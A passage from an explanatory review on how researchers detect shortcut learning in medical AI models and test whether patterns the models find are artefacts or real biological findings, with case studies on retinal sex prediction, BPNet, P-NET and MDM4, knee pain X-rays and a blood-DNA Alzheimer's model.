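The models did worse on roundness, whose effect depends on whether the nodule has internal structure. Without internal structure, an oval shape adds 2 points and a round one subtracts 2. With it, the signs are reversed. The models learned the first half of this rule but not the second. A researcher who varied roundness alone could easily misread the result. If half the nodules in a collection have internal structure, changing them all from round to oval adds 4 points for one half and subtracts 4 for the other, so the average effect is zero even for a model that has learned the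 rule perfectly. Tests on real images have the same weakness, because a chest drain might raise a model's prediction on one kind of X-ray and lower it on another, and the average would hide both effects.

Gallée and colleagues caution that results on these drawings do not transfer directly to real scans. The drawings are useful for checking whether a test can recover a rule that is known to be there.

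### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Researchers can mask, add or vary a feature to test it only if they already suspect that the model relies on it. Explanations such as heat maps should help by highlighting features to test, and Adebayo and colleagues examined whether they do. The team trained image models to depend on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and confirmed the dependence with the spurious score, which was above 0.85. They compared these models with normal ones, which scored below 0.1.

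When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, the heat maps highlighted it. But the maps also falsely highlighted the tag, only somewhat less strongly, for normal models that ignored it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

In a more realistic case, the auditor doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from the two kinds of model in this case and concluded that the maps would not alert the auditor. But for hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. An auditor would still find this difference hard to use, because they normally have no shortcut-free copy of the model for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

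They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

| What participants saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
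| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but the only group that rejected the classifier had been warned and saw scores for how strongly it depended on predefined concepts. Seeing influential training images did not help people tell a good classifier from a bad one, since unwarned participants who saw them gave a normal classifier a 3 as well.

However, a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types on this task. The two positions are compatible if explanations contain traces of a shortcut that people fail to notice.

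Counterfactual images partly solve this problem, because nobody has to specify a suspected feature before the generator changes it. The dermatologists did not set out to test for pink skin, but they still had to notice the change and be able to describe it. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that experts could miss patterns peculiar to AI. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* cites work showing that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it, and an earlier study by the same team found that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease exploit sex and race in brain scans.

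A recent approach uses AI agents to search for possible shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies this to a model that detects collapsed lungs, trained on data in which every patient with a collapsed lung has a chest drain. For each of the model's internal features, an agent receives the five training X-rays that activate the feature most strongly, with the active areas marked, and rates the feature from 0 (clearly evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious). Agents can check far more features than a doctor could. But their instructions already list common shortcuts, such as devices, image borders and printed text, and they would probably miss a shortcut that leaves nothing visible in the marked areas.

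### A feature the model uses may still be biology

A successful test shows that the model uses a feature, but not whether the feature is an artefact, which is unclear for several of the features in this section. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes brown spots around a mole, yet the spots may reflect years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor. Hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is. Žigutytė and colleagues likewise treat their edited slides as hypotheses about biology, not as evidence of a cause.

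Masking has the same ambiguity. Sourget and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks could still detect glaucoma well when researchers removed the optic disc from the photographs. The networks could have been recognising the camera. But glaucoma also thins the layer of nerve fibres across the retina, so they could equally have been detecting the disease in a place where doctors seldom look for it in a photograph.

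## Which checks on new data separate an artefact from a real finding?

To decide whether a feature such as brown spots around a mole is an artefact or a real sign of disease, researchers need new data, ideally from somewhere the suspected artefact does not occur. An artefact can pass some of the available checks as easily as a real finding can.

| Check | If the pattern is an artefact | If it is a real finding |
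|---|---|---|
| Retest on new data from the same source | Usually survives | Survives |
| Correction for many candidates | Usually survives | Survives if strong enough |
| External validation | Fades where its source is absent | Survives |
| Adjustment or matched resampling | Disappears if its source was measured | Survives |
| Negative control | Appears in the control too | Is absent from the control |
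| Genetic evidence | No link between gene variants and outcome | A link only if the marker is a cause |
| Intervention | Changing the marker does nothing | An effect only if the marker is a cause |

Retesting a pattern on new data from the same hospital mostly catches model flaws, because chance patterns rarely recur. Correcting for the number of candidate patterns tested also mostly catches model flaws. External validation, adjustment for confounders and negative controls can expose artefacts in the data.

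### Telling men's retinas from women's

Eye doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but neural networks can, with an AUC of up to 0.97. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what the networks see. They treated the model's explanations only as a source of ideas, which they then tested on separate data:

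1. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, some from a public collection and some from Vancouver General Hospital. Its AUC was 0.66 on new public images and 0.73 on new hospital images. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.
2. They studied heat maps, and photographs altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From this they wrote down 14 hypotheses, each with a measurable quantity and a direction, such as "the vessels have more branches in men".
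3. They measured these quantities in 100 new images and took nine hypotheses forward as significant.
4. They retested the nine on another 400 images, with a correction for the number of tests. Five held up.

The effect sizes below are differences between the average man and the average woman, divided by the standard deviation.

| Measurement | 100 images | 400 images | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
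| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points and ends | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darkness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect was smaller in the larger sample. Some shrinkage is normal, because researchers who keep only the significant results of a small study tend to select those exaggerated by chance. But the drop for vessel branches is more than three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance, so the 100 images may also have differed in some other way, such as quality. The larger sample gives better estimates, which are modest. With an effect of 0.30, a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman about 58%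 of the time.

The evidence for two of the five, total length and the upper outer quarter, is thin. The reported p-values are half of what two-sided tests would give. That is defensible because the hypotheses stated a direction in advance, but these two results would have missed the threshold with two-sided tests. The 500 test images also came from only 367 patients, so the analysis counted some people's two eyes as independent cases.

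A bigger limitation is that all the test images came from a hospital that had also supplied about a third of the images used to develop the network. The retest could therefore expose a chance pattern but not an artefact specific to that hospital. For example, the amount of pigment at the back of the eye varies with ancestry, and the hospital's data did not include ethnicity. If the men and women photographed in Vancouver differed in ancestry, the darker ring in men would recur in every batch of images from there.

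The ring has some outside support. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, part of a series of papers by another research group, reports that the group had earlier found higher green and blue intensities in women's retinas, which is consistent with the ring. Delavari and colleagues point out that this earlier work tested about 40 measurements without correcting for their number. The earlier result is therefore more convincing as a check on a difference that someone else has already specified than as a discovery.

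The researchers also gave 26 ophthalmologists about 15 minutes of training on the new features. Their accuracy at picking the man's retina from a pair rose from 52% to 66%, and 31 people with no medical experience with such images improved just as much. So people can see the features, but they could learn to see a local artefact just as quickly.

### Correcting for many candidates

A researcher who tests 1,000 useless inputs at the usual 5% level will get about 50 significant results. The standard remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

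p ≤ q × k / m

where q is the share of false positives the researcher will accept. Every result up to that rank passes. In the retinal retest, m was 9 and q was 0.05. The fifth-smallest p-value was about 0.027, just under its limit of 0.028, while the sixth was about 0.12, far above its limit of 0.033. Only the nine hypotheses tested on the new images had to enter the calculation, which is a practical advantage of exploring and confirming on separate data.

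Knockoffs are an alternative for inputs that are correlated. For each input, the researcher generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other inputs but no information of its own about the outcome. A model then receives the real inputs and the copies together, and each input gets the score

W = |coefficient of the real input| − |coefficient of its copy|

A useless input is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of inputs with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have a W of t or more, and the researcher chooses the smallest t for which

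(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to 512 features inside a small language model to see which were related to whether a film review was positive. 129 features passed with q set to 0.1. If the method's assumptions hold, at most about 13 of those should be false positives on average.

Those assumptions are doubtful here. The copies came from a bell-shaped distribution, but sparse features are often zero, and one of the ten best was active on only 5% of the sentences. Enkhbayar also describes the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, but a real feature with a weak effect can also miss the threshold.

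More importantly, neither method can detect an artefact. If a hospital tag appears on every X-ray of a younger child, its association with age is real in those data, so the association will pass any correction for chance.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

External validation means testing an unchanged model or marker on people from another place, time or data source. Researchers often skip it. In *Alzheimer's disease digital biomarkers multidimensional landscape and AI model scoping review*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined 86 AI models based on digital signs of the disease, such as speech, eye movements and motor activity. Only two studies included external validation, so the average AUC of 0.887 for models of the disease itself mostly reflects their performance on patients from the same source as their training data. In *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker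 discovery*, Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn that machine learning can find an answer that holds only in one small group of patients.

A model can also lose only some of its accuracy at a new site. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on British retinal photographs. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside images, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the network kept nearly four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The figures don't show which features still worked, and the loss could come from a shortcut or from different cameras. To find out whether a particular pattern holds at the new site, researchers have to measure that pattern there.

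A real finding can fail this check if the new sample is too small or its patients differ in a way that matters, and an artefact can pass it if the new site has the same source of bias. The choice of site therefore matters more than the number of sites. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, describe comparing populations whose confounders are known to differ. For the asthma pattern, a useful hospital would be one that does not send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care more readily than those without it. If the patients with asthma still died less often there, extra intensive care could not be the reason. Zein and Erzurum's study of American inpatients comes close to such a test, since the patients with asthma went to intensive care less often and still had lower odds of dying.

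### Comparing like with like

Researchers can also check whether a pattern remains once the groups being compared are similar. Adjustment uses a statistical model to hold confounders fixed, while matching and resampling choose patients so that the groups resemble each other. Matching showed that the hip fracture network built by Badgeley and colleagues relied on confounders.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used resampling to investigate why networks perform differently for different racial groups. The networks were used to detect fluid around the lungs and to label normal X-rays "no finding". Earlier research had found that such networks wrongly gave Black patients this label more often, which raised the concern that the networks had learned a bias from their training data.

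In CheXpert, a large American collection of X-rays, Black patients were also five to eight years younger on average than the other groups, and a smaller share of them had fluid around the lungs. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set at random, allowing the same X-ray to appear more than once, so that the groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates.

| CheXpert result | Original: Black / White | Resampled: Black / White |
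|---|---|---|
| Patients with a finding whom the network wrongly cleared | 23% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Patients with fluid whom the network detected | 71% / 77% | 72% / 78% |

Age alone can produce a gap like the one in the top row, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network wrongly clears 30% of ill patients under 50 and 15% of older ones, whatever their race. If half of the ill patients in one group are under 50, and a fifth in the other, the network wrongly clears 22.5% of the first group's ill patients and 18% of the second's. The gap disappears when the ill patients in both groups have the same mix of ages.

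The gap in detecting fluid remained after resampling, so differences in age and disease rates do not explain it. Wrong labels might explain it, if doctors systematically misdiagnosed some groups. Glocker and colleagues note that resampling cannot correct such errors.

Adjustment and matching can only account for variables that were measured. *Artificial intelligence-driven multiple sclerosis diagnosis using genomic and medical imaging data* recommends propensity score matching as one remedy for unreliable markers. This method pairs people who had a similar estimated chance of having the marker, but the estimate comes from the recorded variables, so the pairs may still differ in unrecorded ones. Trying several methods on the same data does not help much either. Lawlor and colleagues point out that the methods all share the same measurement errors and missing confounders, so they may agree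 only because they are wrong in the same way. Adjusting for a mediator can also hide a real effect.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome or exposure that the proposed mechanism cannot affect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a control outcome. The exposure must not cause it, and it must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. An association between the exposure and the control outcome then indicates bias.

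The knee X-ray study worked as a negative control, although its target, drinking beer, was a habit rather than a disease. The asthma pattern could be tested in the same way. If overactive immune defences protect people with asthma, those people should survive infections more often, but not broken hips. If hospitals record asthma more carefully in patients well enough to describe their medical history, patients with recorded asthma should do better after a broken hip too. But a hip fracture would be a poor control for the intensive-care explanation, because a doctor who sends a pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care may not send a patient with asthma and a broken hip there.

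Choosing a control with the same biases is the hard part. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) discusses a study in which people who started taking statins were diagnosed with diabetes more often, possibly because they saw doctors more often and had more blood tests. The study used stomach ulcers as its control, but patients usually see a doctor about an ulcer because it hurts, whereas screening often finds diabetes before there are symptoms. A normal rate of ulcers is therefore weak evidence against extra screening. For a condition that only a blood test can reveal, Núñez and Matthews suggest using another blood test result as the control.

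*Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC*, a comparison of immunotherapies for liver cancer, used knee arthritis as a negative control. The drugs should not cause wear in the knee, although immunotherapy can inflame joints. It is less clear that whatever makes one group's cancer worse would also affect how often that group is diagnosed with knee arthritis. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% justified the assumption that the control had the same biases as the main comparison.

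A negative control can also show no association because the control outcome is too rare to reveal one, or because two biases cancel out. *Negative controls* warns that an association with the control may reflect a bias that does not affect the main result.

With dozens of controls, researchers can estimate how large the bias typically is and allow for it. A simple version of the calculation is

z = (estimate − average bias) / √(SE² + SD²)

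where SE is the standard error of the estimate, and SD is how much the bias varies between controls. Suppose a marker has an estimated effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10. Ignoring bias, z is 3 and the p-value is 0.003. If 50 controls that should show no effect have an average of 0.10 and an SD of 0.15, z falls to 1.1 and the p-value rises to about 0.27. The price is that the method will miss more real effects, and it is no more reliable than the ordinary p-value if the controls don't represent the biases at work.

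### Combining the checks: an invented example

No single check is decisive, but researchers can use Bayes' rule to combine the results. Suppose they have ruled out a comparison error and think an unexpected pattern is probably an artefact. They then find the pattern in a second hospital's data, and it passes a negative control.

| | Artefact | Model flaw | Real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
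| Chance of replicating elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability after replication | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Chance of passing the negative control | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both checks | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each explanation by multiplying it by the chance of the result under that explanation, then dividing by the sum of these products. For the replication, the products are 0.18, 0.02 and 0.16, which add up to 0.36, so the probability of an artefact becomes 0.18/0.36, or 0.50.

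Replication nearly rules out a model flaw but leaves an artefact slightly more probable than a real finding. Passing the negative control then makes an artefact much less likely. It isn't evidence against a model flaw, because a chance pattern would not be expected to appear in the control. If the pattern had failed the control, the probability of an artefact would have risen to 0.88.

The replication is this informative only if an artefact would probably not recur at the second hospital. Two hospitals with the same make of scanner can leave the same marks on their images, and two with the same records software or coding rules can produce the same false links between diseases. Suppose these similarities raise an artefact's chance of replicating from 0.3 to 0.7. After a successful replication, the probabilities are 0.70 for an artefact, 0.03 for a model flaw and 0.27 for a real finding. An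 artefact is more likely than it was at the start, because the replication has mainly ruled out chance. Even after the negative control, the probability of a real finding is only 0.50.

The same problem can affect the second step, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that, if the pattern is an artefact, surviving one check doesn't make it more likely to survive the next. That assumption may be wrong if both hospitals misclassify the outcome. *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives a misclassified outcome as an example of an error that can bias the results of several methods in the same direction.

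Triangulation combines approaches whose main biases are unrelated. According to *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, the approaches can differ in their methods, their populations or how they measure the variables. Testing a finding at a second hospital that uses the same scanners and codes changes only the population. Lawlor and colleagues add that the most useful approaches have biases in opposite directions, because their results would then diverge if the finding were an artefact.

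### Is a reproducible marker also a cause?

A pattern that passes all these checks may still not be a cause. Stained fingers would predict lung cancer in any hospital whose patients smoke, but washing off the stains would not prevent the cancer. Such a marker is a real finding and can be used to estimate risk, but anyone who wants to treat patients by changing it needs evidence that it is a cause.

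Mendelian randomisation looks for that evidence in inherited gene variants. People receive their variants at conception, largely independently of their later habits and medical care. If a substance in the blood causes a disease, variants that raise the substance should also raise the risk of the disease. The simplest estimate is

effect of the marker = (variant's effect on the outcome) / (variant's effect on the marker)

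In an invented example, a variant raises the marker by 0.5 units and the log-odds of disease by 0.10, so each unit of the marker raises the log-odds by 0.2. If the marker is only a by-product of the disease or of smoking, the variant should not affect the risk of disease.

The estimate is valid only if the genetic variant affects the marker, has no link to confounders and influences the disease through the marker alone. The last condition is the most likely to fail, because many genes have several functions. Ancestry can also distort the estimate when a variant is more common in a population that has more of the disease for other reasons. A variant with a weak effect on the marker also gives a biased estimate. Many patterns in images, such as the tint of a photograph, have no suitable variant.

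A result of zero does not show that the pattern is an artefact, because a real marker that is not a cause would also give zero.

The most direct test is to change the suspected cause and see what happens. In the laboratory, researchers can switch off a gene that a model ranks highly, although cells in a dish may not respond as a patient would. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should differ in nothing else. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes two cases where trials or patient outcomes contradicted a convincing mechanism. Doctors gave patients drugs against irregular heartbeats to protect them after heart attacks, but the drugs increased deaths. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they expected this to prevent cancer from returning, until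 trials showed the theory was false.

Trials have weaknesses too. Patients who suffer side effects may drop out, leaving groups that differ from each other, and volunteers may not resemble the patients a hospital usually sees. A trial's result can also differ from genetic evidence even when both are correct, because a gene variant may alter a marker for a lifetime while a trial may change it for two years. Lawlor and colleagues therefore advise accounting for the length and timing of exposure before comparing the results.

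## When has a disagreement turned out to be a discovery?

Researchers have applied some of these checks to five models that seemed to have learned something experts did not know. The evidence is strongest for two models in cell biology, because biologists could change living cells and compare the results with the models' output. A third model detected information in knee X-rays about patients' pain that the standard grading misses, though its developers could not say what it was. Two cases from 2026, a blood test for Alzheimer's disease and a search through hospital records, are still unresolved.

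### BPNet and the spacing of binding sites

Transcription factors often help one another bind to DNA, but biologists disagreed about how much the distance between their motifs matters. Some thought the motifs needed a strict arrangement, while others thought almost any arrangement would work. Searches of whole genomes had rarely found spacing rules. Earlier reports about Nanog, a factor active in embryonic stem cells, conflicted even on which motif it binds. *A direct physical interaction between Nanog and Sox2* (2013) reported from test-tube experiments that Nanog and another factor, Sox2, bind a joint motif.

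In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to predict exactly where four transcription factors bind within a stretch of 1,000 DNA letters. Their data covered about 148,000 such stretches in mouse embryonic stem cells. They used DeepLIFT to score how much each letter contributed to the predictions. Around Nanog motifs, the scores rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, roughly one full turn of the DNA helix. Motifs that are a whole number of turns apart lie on the same side of the helix, so proteins bound to them could touch.

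The researchers also experimented on the trained model. They placed one motif in random DNA, recorded the predicted binding, and then added a second motif at various distances:

effect of the second motif = predicted binding at the first motif with both present / predicted binding with the first alone

A value of 1.5 means that the second motif increases binding at the first by half. The effects of a second Nanog motif and of a Sox2 motif on a Nanog motif rose and fell with distance with the same period, and Sox2's effect was strongest within 35 DNA letters. A Nanog motif did not improve the predicted binding of Sox2 in return.

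Avsec and colleagues tested several other explanations for these patterns:

- The laboratory method has biases of its own. The researchers fed a control measurement of these biases into the network during training, so that the part that reads DNA would not have to learn them.
- One training run might have produced the rhythm by accident. Five models trained on different parts of the data all showed it.
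- Some DNA sequences have copied themselves around the genome, carrying several motifs at fixed distances. Most of the commonest exact distances came from such copies. After the researchers removed them, Nanog motifs still lay close to one another and to Sox2 motifs more often than chance would give.
- The model might have invented the rhythm. But the measured binding of Nanog also varied with the distance between motifs in the same way.

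They then edited one region of the stem cell genome that contains both motifs. Changing two letters of the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 from the site, nearly eliminated Nanog binding close by and weakened Nanog binding at the Nanog motif. Changing the Nanog motif weakened Nanog binding in the surrounding DNA but did not affect Sox2 binding. The model had predicted all of these effects. The researchers tested each change in three separately edited cell lines.

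The experiment confirmed that Sox2 helps Nanog bind, and that Nanog does not help Sox2, at least in this region. It did not test the spacing rule, because the edits damaged the motifs without moving them. The two motifs are also about 120 letters apart, far beyond the range in which the model predicted the strongest effect. A direct test would insert five letters between two nearby motifs, which would turn one of them to the opposite side of the helix. Inserting ten or eleven instead would bring it back to the original side. If the spacing rule is right, binding should fall with five letters and recover with ten or eleven.

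A different method later supported the spacing rule. *MEPP* (2022) measured how the positions of other motifs correlate with Nanog binding in more than three million stretches of DNA, excluding highly repetitive ones. It found a repeating pattern of about ten letters in the positions of Sox2 motifs near strongly bound Nanog motifs. *TPCAV* (2026), which looks for known concepts inside genomic models, also found motifs in a periodic pattern, but says this matches BPNet only "to some extent".

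The cause of the rhythm is less clear. Avsec and colleagues suggest that the proteins may touch, or that Nanog may prefer the exposed side of DNA wound around its packing proteins. They found no sign that the joint Nanog-Sox2 motif is bound in cells. The test-tube result may still be right, because a protein may be able to bind a sequence that it rarely uses in a living cell.

### P-NET and the gene MDM4

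P-NET, the prostate cancer network with built-in pathways, led to a claim about a single gene. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained it on mutations and on extra or missing gene copies in 1,013 tumours, 333 of which were advanced cancers that had become resistant to hormone-lowering treatment. On two outside collections of tumours, the network correctly classified 73% of the primary cancers and 80% of the metastatic ones.

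The model's top genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, which are well known in prostate cancer, and MDM4, which was less expected. Biologists already knew that the MDM4 protein suppresses p53, which is made from TP53 and stops damaged cells from multiplying. They knew much less about whether MDM4 helps prostate cancer resist treatment. MDM4's high ranking therefore pointed to a gap in the consensus rather than contradicting it.

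A simple count supports the link, since the resistant tumours were significantly more likely to have many extra copies of MDM4. But a tumour usually copies long stretches of DNA containing many genes, so a neighbouring gene copied along with MDM4 might cause the resistance instead. Experiments on cells can test this by changing one gene at a time.

| Experiment | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
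| Overactivate 17,255 gene sequences, one at a time | Extra MDM4 went with resistance to the drug enzalutamide | One cell line |
| Deplete MDM4 with gene editing | Cells multiplied more slowly in all four lines tested | All four lines descend from one patient's tumour |
| Give cells a drug that blocks MDM4 | Cells with normal TP53 were more sensitive than those with mutated TP53 | The drug also blocks a related protein, MDM2 |

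Another possible weakness of the gene-editing experiment is that its controls targeted a jellyfish gene that human cells lack, so the editing tool presumably made no cut in the control cells' DNA. Cutting DNA can itself slow the growth of cells with normal TP53. Control guides that cut a harmless part of the genome would show how much of the slowdown came from losing MDM4.

Elmarakeby and colleagues proposed blocking MDM4 in patients whose tumours have normal TP53. Later laboratory and animal work in *Targeting MDM4 as a Novel Therapeutic Approach in Prostate Cancer* (2022) supports MDM4 as a target, but not limiting treatment to those patients. It found that MDM4 also promotes prostate cancer when p53 is mutated or absent, and that blocking MDM4 in cells with mutated p53 made them stop dividing or die. The drug experiment suggests the opposite about which tumours would respond, so it is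 still unsettled which patients to treat. In July 2026, the review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* still called MDM4 a "potential therapeutic target".

MDM4 also kept a positive score when Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied their correction for the network's wiring. The rest of the ranking deserves more caution. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the network that reached a median AUC of 0.91, close to the original 0.93. But its list of the 20 most important genes changed more from run to run than the lists from two older kinds of model, random forests and support vector machines. A researcher who picked another surprising gene from a single run would have weaker grounds for an experiment.

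### Pain that knee X-ray grades miss

Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays on a scale of 0 to 4, developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

A 2021 study challenged this view with a neural network that predicts a patient's self-reported pain score, from 0 to 100, from the X-ray alone. The researchers trained it on images from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others. They then compared how much of the difference in pain between Black and other patients remained after adjusting for each measure of severity.

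| Adjusted for | Remaining difference in pain | Share of the difference explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | |
| Standard grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection in which networks later "predicted" whether people drink beer, so a shortcut is a serious possibility. An obvious one would be to rely on differences between clinical centres. The researchers trained the network on X-rays from four of the project's five centres and tested it on those from the fifth, repeating this for each centre. A shortcut tied to one centre cannot explain why the network's score still accounted for an average of 31% of the racial difference in pain, compared with 7% for the standard grade.

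The researchers also checked whether the network had only relearned what radiologists already record. Nineteen standard features of the X-rays, including the grade, together explained 73% of the variation in the network's score. But the score was just as strongly related to pain after they adjusted for all 19, so some of the remaining 27% carried information about pain.

Race is a harder shortcut to exclude, because a network can recognise it at every centre. If a network gave Black patients a higher pain score just because of their race, adjusting for that score would remove the racial difference in pain without revealing anything about knees. The study's score still predicted pain among people of the same race, income group and level of education, so the network did not rely on race alone, but race may still have contributed to the 43%.

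In a further experiment, the researchers trained a network on no Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. Its score explained roughly 20% of the racial difference in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups explained about twice as much as this network. The researchers attribute the improvement to networks learning more about knees from a diverse group, but some of it could come from recognising race.

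There is therefore good evidence within this project that X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade misses, though the researchers called for tests in independent populations. They could not say which features of the knee carry the information, and a heat map that highlights the joint does not identify them. Using the network's score in place of the grade would double the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%, but the study could not show whether the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

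### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, uses these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire, a company that develops methods for inspecting the inside of AI models, tried to find out how Pleiades does this and described the attempt in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026).

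Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help to control genes, and the team expected Pleiades to rely on it. Cancer researchers had studied the length of DNA fragments in blood, but nobody had done so systematically for Alzheimer's. The classifier was trained on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were matched for age and sex.

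The analysis had three steps:

1. The researchers trained probes, which are small models that try to read one named property from a large model's internal activity. The probes could read a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less well. This shows that Pleiades represents both properties, not that the diagnosis depends on them.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same internal activity and used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
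3. They built a simple replacement model that uses only fragment length. They started with seven measures, such as the median length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA. That gives 2,478 candidates. They repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 candidates that passed at least 90 times. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combined the 11.

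The researchers then tested this model on 25 people from OPTIMA, another group of patients and controls. They built comparison models in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. AUROC is another name for AUC.

| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
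| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the markers in earlier research. That is uncertain, because there were only 25 people and the intervals overlap widely. The lower end of the interval for fragment length is 0.56, barely better than guessing (0.5). If 12 of the 25 had the disease (an invented figure), moving one of them from the highest score to the lowest would reduce the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08.

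The team also sees a sign of real biology in how Pleiades represents fragment length. When they plotted the model's internal activity for fragments of different lengths, the points formed a U-shaped curve with unusual bending near 167 letters, the typical length of DNA wrapped around one packing unit in a cell. However, they describe the curvature there as a minimum in the results section and as a peak in the discussion. If they would have counted either as support, the match with known biology is weak evidence.

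#### Could the handling of the blood explain it?

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect "artifacts of data collection" instead of the disease. The concern is realistic because white blood cells keep dying in the tube after blood is drawn, releasing long pieces of DNA. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* (2018) compared 219 clinical samples and found shorter fragments in those processed immediately than in archived ones. It also found that fragment size varied significantly between seven extraction kits. *Pre‐analytical optimization of cell‐free DNA and extracellular vesicle‐derived DNA for mutation detection* (2026) found that the concentration of DNA in the blood rose significantly when processing was delayed by 24 hours. *The ctDNA Paradigm* (2026), a review, adds that burst red blood cells or incomplete separation of the plasma can alter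 fragmentation patterns.

Careful handling can prevent much of this. In the 2018 study, blood from 23 healthy volunteers showed no significant difference in fragment size between ordinary tubes processed within an hour and stabilising tubes processed after 24 or 72 hours. *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics* (2025) lists 27 studies of blood handling and calls their recommendations "somewhat contradictory", partly because few of them used the same methods. Handling can therefore change fragment length, but the literature doesn't show that it did so in the Oxford samples.

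Handling could explain the result only if it differed between patients and controls. For example, a memory clinic might process patients' blood immediately while the controls' blood waited for a courier. The patients would then appear to have shorter fragments. Very short fragments were prominent among the 11 selected measures, and Goodfire interprets them as a sign of disrupted gene regulation in dying cells.

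The researchers reduced the risk by ranking the DNA regions within each person, which cancels out only changes that affect every region equally. Suppose 20 of 100 fragments in region A are short (20%), and 30 of 200 in region B (15%). If dying white blood cells add 150 long fragments to each region, the shares of short fragments fall to 8.0% in A and 8.6% in B, so B now ranks higher.

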